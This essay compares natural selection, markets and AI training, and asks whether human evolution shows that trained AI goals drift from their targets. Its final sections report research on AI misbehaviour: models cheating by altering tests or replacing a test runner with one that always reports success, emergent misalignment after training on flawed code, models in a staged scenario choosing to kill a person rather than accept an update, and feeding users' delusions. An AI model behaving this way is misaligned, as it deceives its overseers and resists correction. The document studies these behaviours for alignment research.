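In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that economists may treat firms as if they maximised their expected returns, even though managers do no such calculation. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which are arranged as if each were seeking the most sunlight because leaves grow better where there is more sun. Similarly, he argued, firms whose behaviour happens to maximise returns will prosper and expand, while the others lose resources. Friedman thought this natural selection helped to justify the assumption, though he put more weight on the assumption's record of successful predictions.

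Friedman's claim goes much further than Alchian's. Selection can only keep the best of what firms have tried, and Alchian doubts that firms can find the best option by trial and error. He compares a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. When conditions change, a firm cannot tell whether its last move was an improvement. Okasha and Paternotte similarly doubted whether good variants will arise and spread among organisms.

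A business practice needs some form of inheritance to spread. Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. When managers cannot work out the best policy, they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup on costs. Some make mistakes in copying and so innovate by accident.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated routines, a firm's regular ways of doing things, as the equivalent of genes. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, develop this idea using a distinction from the philosophy of biology between replicators, such as genes, which are copied, and interactors, such as organisms, whose fate in their environment determines which replicators continue. They classify habits and routines as replicators and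 firms as interactors.

Copying a habit is less direct than copying a gene. One person imitates the behaviour that another's habit produces, and in time it becomes their habit too. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that the copy is imperfect. Part of the original may be know-how that nobody can put into words, and the copier may also pick up behaviour unrelated to the original habit.

### Do firms evolve?

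Yudkowsky's main objection in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* is that companies copy themselves poorly. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be duplicated in a spin-off. The spin-off therefore resembles its parent only loosely, and selection can accumulate few improvements. He adds that there have been at most about ten generations of companies, which would limit selection even if they copied themselves perfectly.

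He also puts the objection in terms of bits. Complex features of companies take hundreds of bits to specify, and bankruptcy explains only a handful. As a rough check, if half of all firms fail in each generation, survival supplies at most one bit per generation. Ten generations of perfect inheritance would supply at most ten bits, far too few to specify an accounting system or an assembly line. The rest must have come from the people who designed these systems. In biology, mutations are random and selection accounts for nearly all of the design, whereas in business people design elaborate changes and the market tests them.

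A commenter on the post replied that companies don't have to reproduce, because a successful idea is likely to be copied by other companies. Another commenter answered that W. Edwards Deming and others tried to introduce statistical quality control into American manufacturing from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, but few companies adopted it. The first commenter then weakened "is likely to be" to "conceivably could be".

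The essayist Gwern Branwen agrees with Yudkowsky in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Branwen argues that if firms evolved as organisms do, the most efficient one would copy itself across industries until almost every business was descended from it. Instead, large differences in efficiency persist between firms, and successful firms tend to become sluggish. Branwen adds that, apart from gains from new technology, the average firm seems little more efficient than the average firm of 50 years ago. But this excludes a lot, because new technology is among the things that firms copy from one another most successfully.

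Imitation seems to answer part of the objection, because it lets a practice outlive the firm that invented it and spread much faster than firms could reproduce. But managers choose what to copy by judging, as best they can, what made another firm succeed. Imitation is therefore partly selection by human intelligence, and where it produces complex organisations, it supports Yudkowsky's view of where the complexity comes from.

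Alchian's wage example still holds despite the objection, because it doesn't require firms to reproduce. A firm only has to stay roughly the same while its rivals shrink or close. This kind of selection can change how common existing practices are within a few years, even if it cannot build new ones.

### Planning inside firms, bankruptcy outside

Branwen uses an old puzzle about firms to ask what the market adds if people do most of the designing. Markets are supposed to be good at allocating resources, yet most firms rely on managers' orders instead of internal markets. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows organisations in green and market transactions in red. The visitor would report "large green areas interconnected by red lines", and might wonder why anyone calls this a market economy. Ronald Coase's explanation for why firms work this way was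 that dealing through markets has its own costs, such as negotiation, risk and the chance of betrayal.

Branwen describes a market as "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares the offers people bring to it, but somebody has to think of those offers. He therefore separates two levels of optimisation. Inside the firm, people and software plan quickly, using internal measures such as daily users. The market tests the result slowly, by whether the firm makes money or goes bankrupt.

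Neither level would work well alone. A manager whose only feedback was bankruptcy would receive one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions, and could not tell whether the cause was the wrong accountant, the wrong city or a war. Internal measures give much faster and more detailed feedback, but they are proxies, so a firm can improve all of them while heading for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy eventually ends such plans, but Branwen notes that a company as large as the retailer Sears may take decades to fail.

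His model for this arrangement is a system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in 2018. Thirty AI agents learned to play a team version of capture the flag in the video game Quake. Within a match, each agent learned from frequent internal rewards for events such as taking a flag. Between matches, a slower process evaluated agents only on whether they won, so an agent that collected points while its team lost would eventually be replaced. The replacements were copies of better agents with some changes, including to their internal rewards.

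An important difference is that DeepMind's outer process copied the winners, while bankruptcy only removes losing firms. Branwen acknowledges this, and expects the outer check on firms to maintain a baseline or bring modest improvement, not the steady gains of animal breeding or AI training.

He also calls bankruptcy a "ground-truth" test that firms cannot cheat, which seems too generous. By his own account, some large firms stay in business through monopoly power or influence over their regulators. Even if firms could not cheat, profit would measure only what customers will pay, minus the costs that the firm itself bears. A factory whose smoke makes its neighbours ill can therefore stay profitable year after year, and a firm that makes medicine for people without money will go bankrupt.

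## How AI training compares with natural selection and with markets

### Three optimisers in AI

People who call AI an optimiser may mean a training run, a trained model, or the population of models in use. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, separates the training run from the trained model in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) In his example, a program learns to play Pac-Man. The trained model reads the screen's pixels and outputs moves. The training run is another algorithm, probably gradient descent, that edits the model until it plays well. Over months and years, developers and customers also change the population by keeping some models and dropping others.

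Natural selection is a better comparison for the population of AI models than for a training run or a trained model. A training run moves towards a target, but it usually adjusts a single model, so it lacks the varied individuals that Lewontin's conditions require. The population of models more plausibly meets those conditions. Models differ, some attract more users, and new ones resemble the successful ones because developers reuse code, data and methods. The trained Pac-Man player is not like natural selection at all. It is a controller in Demski's sense, and its biological counterpart is an animal.

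### What varies and what is inherited

Gradient descent and natural selection have more in common mathematically than this suggests. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives one formula for both:

change in θ = M f + b + ξ.

Here θ is a list of a population's average traits or a model's parameters. The force, f, is the slope of fitness or performance with respect to each trait or parameter. The metric, M, determines how far θ moves for a given slope. The bias, b, covers other systematic changes, such as differences between parents and offspring, and ξ is noise.

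In natural selection, M is a table of how the traits vary and covary in the population. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.5, and each extra unit of the first adds 0.1 to relative fitness while the second has no effect. The first trait's mean then rises by 0.1. The second's also rises, by 0.05, because the traits covary, which is called a correlated response. A trait that doesn't vary can't change, however useful a change would be. In the simplest form of gradient descent, M is only a step size, so a parameter with zero slope stays where it is. Engineers can choose a more elaborate M, which isn't possible in natural selection.

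Frank admits that the formula is at first only a way of dividing change into parts, so it does not show that the two processes produce similar results. Training also adjusts a model's parameters rather than its behaviours directly. One parameter can affect many behaviours, so training a model to do one thing may change how it does another.

AI training and natural selection differ more sharply in what is inherited. Each step of gradient descent starts from exactly the parameters that the last step produced. Animals also learn, but their offspring inherit their genes and not what they learned. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, at two per second. These updates are lost when the person dies, apart from what culture passes on.

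Learning can still affect what evolves. Frank simplifies a model by Hinton and Nowlan in which a genotype is a string of 20 bits and only one of the roughly one million possible strings has high fitness. Selection can't approach that string gradually, because a string with 19 correct bits does no better than one with none. But if individuals can flip bits at random during their lives, those born closer to the right string are more likely to find it and have more offspring, so selection gradually improves the inherited strings. Some AI methods similarly discard what a model learned and keep only a better starting point, whereas ordinary training keeps the learned parameters.

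### How much feedback each step carries

An organism's whole life provides natural selection with roughly one number, its count of offspring, which does not show which genes helped. Gradient descent uses more information from each trial. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the network from the error and computes a slope for every parameter, which gives four billion numbers per step for a model with four billion parameters. These slopes show which way to move each parameter, though they are not independent facts because they all come from the same examples.

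Methods called evolution strategies don't use these slopes. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes, the program makes several copies of a model, adds small random numbers to all the parameters of each copy, and gives each copy a single score. It then averages the random changes, weighted by score, and moves the model in that direction. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used this approach to teach networks to play Atari games in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. It matched a gradient-based method on most games but used 3 to 10 times as much data. Leaving out backpropagation and some related calculations partly offset this, because it cut the computation by a factor of about three.

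In theory, the disadvantage should grow with the size of the model. *A Novel Evolution Strategy with Directional Gaussian Smoothing for Blackbox Optimization* (2020) cites a bound under which, with random sampling, the number of trials needed to estimate the slopes to a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of parameters. But in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues trained language models with up to eight billion parameters using only 30 copies per step. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters or fewer. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, one three-billion-parameter model improved from 10% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning result on the same model.

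This may be partly because many parameters don't matter to the task. Salimans and colleagues point out that feeding a simple model every input twice doubles its parameters without making the problem harder. Training also needs to make progress only on average, so it can work without an accurate estimate of every slope. These language models had already acquired most of their knowledge through gradient descent, so the result isn't evidence that an evolutionary search could have trained them from scratch.

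The difference in feedback also narrows in reinforcement learning. When a model predicts the next word, the text supplies the correct answer every time. In a game, nobody can compute how a small change in the program's parameters would affect the score, so the program has to try random actions and observe the results. According to Salimans and colleagues, the noise in its estimate of how to improve grows almost in proportion to the number of actions before the reward arrives, whereas the noise in an evolution strategy's estimate doesn't depend on that number. An agent that receives one score after hours of work is therefore more like an organism in this respect than a model learning to predict text is.

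### When evolutionary search follows a gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a very simple kind of evolution is gradient descent plus noise. Take one network and add to each parameter a random number of typical size σ. If the error falls, keep the mutation. If the error rises by some amount Δ, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔ), where a larger β means stricter selection. For small mutations,

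average change per trial = −(βσ²/2) × slope of the error.

If selection rejects every harmful mutation, the average movement is still straight downhill, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is. The earlier program for finding the square root of two shows why. Raising a guess of 1 reduces the error. With σ = 0.001, half of the mutations raise the guess, by 0.0008 on average, and selection rejects the other half, so the guess rises by about 0.0004 per trial.

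The researchers checked the result with networks of 90 and 7,489 parameters that learned to reproduce a wave. Individual evolutionary runs varied, but the average of 100 or more runs had nearly the same parameters as the network trained by gradient descent. The equivalence is exact only as mutation size approaches zero. It fails for large mutations, for populations whose members exchange information, and for mutations that change a network's structure. Living things mix their genes through sex and sometimes duplicate whole genes, so the theorem covers only a small part of biological evolution.

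*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) explains another difference: an evolution strategy with larger random changes improves the average score of a cloud of variants rather than the score of the single model at its centre. It therefore favours broad peaks over narrow ones, much like the "survival of the flattest" in biology. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this also makes rewards harder to cheat. When they trained models to give concise answers, those trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless training included a penalty, while those trained with the evolution strategy kept giving reasonable answers.

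### Equal scores, different models

With a billion parameters, a random mutation of this kind has a total length of about 32,000σ, of which only about 0.4σ, on average, is downhill. The rest is in directions that have little to do with the target. To measure the consequences, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model with either an evolution strategy or GRPO, a common gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on Countdown rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with the evolution strategy and to 74.5% with GRPO, but the evolution strategy moved the parameters 87 times as far.

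If the reward had no influence at all, the parameters would wander at random, and the expected square of the distance travelled would be

α² × T × d / N,

where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of parameters and N the number of copies per step. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, this is 7,500, so the distance is about 87. The measured distance was 87.3. After 400 steps the formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.0. Almost all of the movement was drift, and the part that taught the model Countdown was tiny by comparison.

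Hoy and colleagues also changed the training task midway, from Countdown to mathematics, then chemistry, then reading comprehension. Both methods adapted to the changes. But across three repetitions with the evolution strategy, average accuracy on Countdown fell from 74.5% to 64.9% by the end, while with GRPO it stayed near 70%. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose slightly with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that models lost earlier skills, and describes this as an obstacle to wide use of the method. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, however, the evolution strategy improved instruction-following by 2.2 points, while GRPO reduced it by 1.3.

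### Prices and slopes

Markets use both kinds of feedback. Bankruptcy resembles a trial in an evolution strategy because it gives one result for everything a firm did. A price is closer to a slope. In the Fisher market, for example, prices are the slopes of the weighted sum that the market maximises. Prices and gradients are reliable only for small changes. They also leave out whatever the underlying measure leaves out, so prices omit externalities, and an outcome that doesn't affect the reward produces no gradient in training.

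An AI training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the reward, then adjusts the parameters itself. In a market, prices emerge from trade and each firm decides how to respond, which may include lobbying the government for a subsidy. The market's target also shifts as people gain or lose wealth, whereas a training reward stays the same until a developer changes it.

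### Which part of AI corresponds to evolution?

The most familiar mapping equates evolution with the training run and the human brain with the trained model. On this view, a model may come to pursue goals other than its target, or gain abilities much faster than training adds them, because human beings did both. Byrnes thinks the mapping requires an automatic search that does the main design work and a product that can think without further help from the search. In 2021 he doubted that AGI would arise this way. He argued that automatic search suits programs that need little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms need a lot of compute and rest on a few simple principles that people can work out. Language models now do long pieces of work without any change to their parameters, so his doubt that the product would think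 without further search looks weaker than it did.

In the analogy Byrnes prefers, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, including the reward function, and a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training. Engineers take the place of evolution. Pope similarly argues that ancient and modern people are the products of two separate training runs, rather than one trained system in two environments. If this mapping holds, a model's goals will depend on its rewards and training data, roughly as a person's values depend on innate drives and upbringing. On this view, researchers should study how children acquire values rather than evolution's failure to make people care much about their genes.

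Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, instead applies evolution to the whole industry in "Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans". As *The Selfish Machine* summarises the paper, competition among corporations and militaries selects among AI systems. Hendrycks predicts that selfish systems will spread even if no developer wants them. This could be true whichever of the other mappings is right, because it concerns which models people keep, not how training shapes each one.

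### Who holds the levers

The mappings also differ in how much control they imply, since a designer has different levers over each process.

| Process | Target | Variation | Inspection | Stopping or reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Nobody chooses it, though people change it by changing environments | Mutation and the mixing of genes supply it | Nobody checks organisms before they reproduce | Nobody can stop it as a whole |
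| Selective breeding | The breeder chooses which traits to favour | The breeder picks the parents but not the mutations | The breeder sees some traits and may miss others | The breeder can stop, but may be unable to restore lost variation |
| Markets | Buyers' spending sets it, and taxes can shift it | Firms propose products, and governments can ban some | Prices and accounts omit externalities | Governments can close firms but rarely undo what they did |
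| AI training | The developer sets it, usually through a proxy | The developer chooses the data, the network and the starting point | Tests show behaviour, but the parameters are hard to interpret | The developer can halt the run and return to a saved copy |
| Competition among AI systems | Customers, investors and rival states set it together | Many developers supply it | Each developer mainly inspects its own models | A developer can withdraw its own service but not a rival's, or copies that others hold |

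A developer has more of these levers during training than a breeder or a government does and, unlike them, can return exactly to an earlier state. Inspection is the weakest lever. For example, a developer who looked only at Countdown scores could not have told Hoy's two models apart. Once a model is in use, competition also limits what its developer can do, because customers who dislike a change may move to another company.

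### When an argument from analogy is sound

Some analogies support precise predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of engineers who predict the stresses in a planned structure by building a model with flowing liquid. This works because equations of the same form govern the twisting of solid objects and the flow of an ideal fluid.

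The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two cases from the causal connections within each case. Even many similarities make a weak analogy if they have no causal connection to the feature being predicted. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry on analogy, says that anyone using one must explain explicitly how the shared features produce the result in the known case, and that no critical difference can prevent that result in the new case. No formal rule determines which differences are critical, so people need to know something about both cases to judge.

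Pope illustrates the second requirement with an imaginary company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its accidents. He concludes that people should stop citing an evolutionary outcome as evidence about AI once they understand its cause and know that the cause is absent from AI development. This seems right as long as the known cause is the whole explanation. If leaking fuel tanks also contributed to the explosions, other carmakers could learn from them.

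Natural selection cannot favour one of two organisms that are equally fit in their present climate, even if only one of them could survive a colder one. Likewise, the reward gives gradient descent no basis for favouring one of two models that score the same on every training task, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. High reward therefore does not guarantee good behaviour in untested conditions, though it doesn't make bad behaviour likely either. This comparison passes the test because the conclusion follows from a feature the two processes share, which is that they respond to candidates only through their scores. The extra feedback in gradient descent does not change the conclusion, because its billions of slopes are all slopes of the same score.

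The fact that evolution took billions of years does not mean that AI must take a very long time to reach human intelligence. Evolution was slow because generations last for days or decades, each life supplies only about one number as feedback, and chance eliminates most useful mutations. Gradient descent has none of these limits. Byrnes adds that early humans had little reason to share ideas when nobody was listening, whereas an AI system can learn from an existing culture. Both processes search an enormous space without a blueprint, but that similarity alone is little guide to how long the search will take.

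## Does human evolution show that trained goals go astray?

Natural selection and gradient descent respond to candidates only through their scores, so neither can distinguish two candidates that score equally well for different reasons. Many writers on AI risk offer human beings as proof that this leads to trouble. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, the spread of their genes through their own offspring and through relatives.
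2. Humans pursue other things, as their use of contraception shows.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respect that caused this gap.
4. Therefore, a trained AI will have learned goals other than its target.

### From an illustration to a prediction

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument its technical vocabulary. They were concerned with trained models that search internally for plans that score highly by some standard. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because it sits one level below the training process that produced it. Its relation to that process is

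θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π_θ for its behaviour. O_base is the target, O_mesa is the learned goal, E is an average over situations, and argmax means "the option that maximises". Training selects parameters based on the behaviour they produce, so the learned goal affects which parameters are selected only through that behaviour.

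Suppose every door in a set of training mazes is red. A model rewarded for reaching doors may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either goal will earn full reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a model that learned to seek red things will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate this. Plants follow rules that natural selection set in advance, whereas humans make plans, and some of those plans, such as deciding not to have children, do badly by evolution's standard. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny, and they base their case on other arguments.

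*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies much more heavily on the comparison. Its core claim, as Hanson (2025) paraphrases it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, is that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in other conditions. Nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream, or sex with contraception. Another of the book's examples is the sweetener sucralose. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* explains that selection gave humans a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy, and people then found something sweet that supplies none. The reviewer suspects that the analogy obscures more than it reveals. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's goals will almost certainly not match human ones, however developers train it. That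 claim is much stronger than an existence proof can support, since such a proof shows only that a gap can arise.

### Was fitness ever the target?

The first premise is loosely worded. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets every pale moth breed but only half of the dark ones. If the two kinds are otherwise alike, pale moths then have twice the fitness of dark ones. The breeder is selecting for paleness, and fitness measures how strongly, so it would be odd to say that the breeder is optimising for fitness. Whatever trait a breeder favours will have the highest fitness, because favouring a trait means letting its carriers leave more offspring.

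Some critics of the argument think that evolution in the wild also selects for particular traits as conditions change, rather than for a single lasting thing called fitness. Most of England's peppered moths were pale until soot blackened some cities. Dark moths then became common because birds could no longer see them easily, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. On their view, evolution likewise selected humans for hunger, sexual desire, care for children and much else, and humans still have all of these drives. An AI developer who kept to one target throughout might therefore expect a closer match between that target and the AI's goals than evolution ever produced.

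Defenders reply that cause and effect run in different directions in breeding and in the wild. The breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines the moths' fitness. In the wild, whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce will spread, so reproduction is the constant and colour is only a means to it. Training can work the same way. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against copies of itself may pick up a tactic that beats weak opponents and drop it once the copies learn to defend against it, but winning remains the target.

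The critics reply that the Go program is rewarded directly for winning, which shapes it from the start to evaluate positions by whether they lead to a win. Selection could not shape early humans to value the spread of their genes in this way, because no early human had the concept of a gene. This difference is real, but it bears less on what selection optimised than on whether AI training resembles selection in the relevant respect.

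Describing evolution's target differently does not remove the problem. In a cold climate, selection for long fur and selection for reproduction favour the same animals until the climate changes. Likewise, a developer who rewards kind answers also rewards anything that coincides with kindness on the training tasks, such as a habit of pleasing whoever assigns the scores.

So the first premise is inaccurate if it means that evolution had a fixed goal for humans. The argument needs only a weaker claim, which is hard to dispute: selection preserved human drives because of their effects on reproduction, and the drives can outlast those effects.

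### Have humans failed by evolution's standard?

One objection to the second premise is that many people want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that sperm banks have to pay their donors, whereas men who wanted to maximise their offspring would pay the banks. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. In the most industrialised regions, births fell from roughly three or four per woman in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023.

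Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. It makes the child immune to every illness without changing the child's personality. They expect nearly all parents would eventually accept it once it proved safe and cheap, even though it would end their genetic line. If that is right, parents care about their children and hardly at all about their genes.

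The thought experiment is better evidence than contraception, because people limited their families long before they had modern contraceptives. The anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy found that 54 of 141 births they studied among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia ended in infanticide. So sexual desire alone was never enough to produce surviving descendants. People also had to want to raise a child, and they weighed that against their other desires. Foragers, who must carry and feed a child for years before it can help them, tend to have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. People who choose small families today may be weighing the same desires as their ancestors did, in new conditions.

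Most defenders of the argument can accept this, because they claim only that humans' old drives now have different effects, not that humans recently acquired new ones. Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) adds that such differences tend to grow. Two standards that agree in ordinary conditions often diverge widely at the extremes, so a mind with more power to get what it wants will expose a previously harmless mismatch.

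Jacob Cannell objects to the second premise from the opposite side. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that humans are an enormous success by evolution's measure, which he takes to be roughly the number of copies of their genes. He scores humans above 10,000, compared with 1 for a typical great ape species. He grants that evolution did not make people reason only about genetic fitness, though he thinks some people consciously pursue something like it. He cares about the combined result of several overlapping drives, however often any one of them fails. He also argues that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by clever dinosaurs or elephants that then died out. Cannell concedes that we could not have observed our own extinction, but this does not explain why we find no traces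 of other civilisations that died out.

One commenter on Cannell's post replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever their total number. A gene that helps its carriers at everyone's expense can spread through a whole species, as selfishness does in Gardner's example, even if the species then dies out. Cannell answered that this standard leads to absurd results, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would count as a complete success if all ten survivors carried it. The commenter accepted that result, because evolution is not directed at avoiding extinction.

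The commenter is right about how selection works within a species, but that does not make humanity a failure. Cannell's main point does not depend on the exact measure, because people have not so far endangered their species by reproducing too little, whatever their motives for reproducing. Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* similarly concludes that humanity is plausibly doing "astonishingly well" by natural selection's goals, though it is still at risk of destroying itself.

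Cannell and Grace assess an outcome, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe motives. Both descriptions seem correct, and together they weaken the argument that mismatched goals lead to disaster. A designer could get good results for a long time from a system whose goals don't include the designer's target. How long this lasts depends partly on whether anything corrects the system when it drifts. If birth rates fall, people who strongly want large families will leave more descendants, and if that desire is heritable, selection will make it more common. But this takes many generations, and technology now changes much faster. AI developers can correct a model in days, provided they notice the problem and still control the model.

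### What caused the gap, and does AI training share it?

There are good reasons why selection gave humans simpler goals than fitness. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, points out that an organism would need an absurd amount of computation to work out how each possible action affected its expected number of descendants. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. The child would learn not to stub its toe only by realising that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who feels pain can learn this with much less computation. Hubinger and colleagues describe such proxies as computation that selection did in advance, so that the brain could work on better plans.

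Early humans also had no way to learn what selection favoured. They had no evidence that DNA existed, so a brain that valued genetic fitness would have needed the concept built in, and all of its inherited instructions had to fit into the genome. But food and pain take little genetic information to specify, because they are closely related to what people sense.

Human ancestors could not represent evolution's target, genetic fitness, but this limitation is largely absent from modern AI training. A language model has read a great deal about what people value and can often describe its developers' wishes accurately. Developers also adjust its parameters directly, whereas evolution had to work through a genome. If humans have proxy goals mainly because their ancestors could not represent the target, the human case is weak evidence about a system that can.

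Defenders reply that understanding a goal is different from having it. People have long understood what a grandchild is, yet few judge every decision by its effect on their number of grandchildren. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model can predict and imitate friendliness without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. The grandchild example isn't decisive, though. Ancestral brains may have relied on proxies because reasoning about grandchildren was too slow and error-prone, and if so, a machine that reasons faster would need proxies less.

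Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the differences between natural selection and gradient descent make the problem worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, which is too little for a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and genes that made them genuine friends were a simple way to achieve this. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it is under less pressure to find the simple solution. This is plausible but speculative, since they acknowledge that biologists are still guessing at how friendship evolved. It also weakens the original argument, because the more gradient descent differs from natural selection, the less anyone can infer about AI from the human case.

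The other proposed difference is that developers can watch, test and retrain. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope argues that the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so selection could not penalise people for liking it too much. An AI developer who dislikes some behaviour can put the model in the situation that produces it and penalise the behaviour there. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, similarly compares training to breeding, in which breeders choose the traits they want.

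How much this helps depends on which differences in goals the developer can detect. Hubinger and colleagues describe a training environment in which pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, and always does so after ten seconds. A model with the goal of lighting the lamp and a model with the goal of pressing the button will behave identically there. A developer who thinks of this difference can test for it by disconnecting the button, whereas natural selection could never run such a test. But some tests are hard to devise. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot has the goal of minimising the total amount of matter in existence, and its model of the world wrongly implies that cleaning destroys dirt. It will clean well in every test until that error is corrected.

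A further difficulty is that punishment may remove the visible sign of a goal and leave the goal itself. *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a satire of the plan to fix problems as they arise, has a captive who mentions an unwelcome thought. His captor beats him and announces that he no longer wants what he wanted. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a related warning that OpenAI published in 2023: people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so methods that depend on such supervision will stop working. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is where Yudkowsky and Soares work.)

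These replies show only that retraining may fail. Pope's objection still defeats the inference from ice cream to AI, since evolution had no means of correction. Researchers can find out whether correction works on AI by studying AI directly.

### What trained models have done

Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the 2025 book contains no theory that data could refute. The supplement offers something close to a test. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a model with strange goals would be helpful most of the time, as would a model that truly wants to help. They expect the two to differ in unusual situations, and list cases in which models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming tasks. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine of ten models chose to kill a person rather than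 accept an update, or at least acted out that choice. ChatGPT fed some users' delusions, although if asked, it would say that doing so is harmful.

*Alignment will happen by default*, from November 2025, draws the opposite conclusion from the same generation of models. It describes them as "really nice and somewhat naive" and says they have stayed so under increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. Neither set of observations settles the question, because a bad act can have several causes. The model may be confused, acting out a role, or doing what a user asked. Anthropic's (2026) study of models from six companies separates harmful compliance with a request from cases in which a model pursues its own ends, and only the latter would be evidence of a learned goal.

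Experiments that compare a model before and after a particular kind of training are more informative. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of code with security flaws, but on no other kind of misbehaviour. Some of the models nevertheless began to give malicious advice, act deceptively and assert that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen, a Chinese model.

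Later experiments used reinforcement learning and studied reward hacking, or earning reward by cheating. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes some tests might alter the tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on invented documents that described ways to cheat, then had it practise on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the model learned to cheat and became misaligned on every evaluation, including tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and faking good behaviour.

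Other groups have found weaker results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced the procedure with open models, because outsiders can't access Claude's parameters or Anthropic's training tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov report that these models consistently learned to cheat but became more broadly misaligned only in some runs, with average misalignment rates of about 4 to 12% in the best cases.

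Yudelson and Ivanov left out the invented documents. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of programming tasks and let them discover how to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Once, when the tests were hard to alter, it replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models also cheated more often on unfamiliar tasks. But they scored about zero on the six tests of misalignment that MacDiarmid's team had used and on questions about their character. The only exception was a test of interference with monitoring, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

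The researchers tried to provoke a broader change by telling the models during training that cheating would be "terrible and evil". Cheating fell briefly, then recovered, and the models' other behaviour did not get worse. Yet both models do become broadly misaligned when trained on examples, as Betley's team did. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models mostly learned a set of tricks, not a general drive for reward, but they admit that longer or better-tuned training might have produced such a drive.

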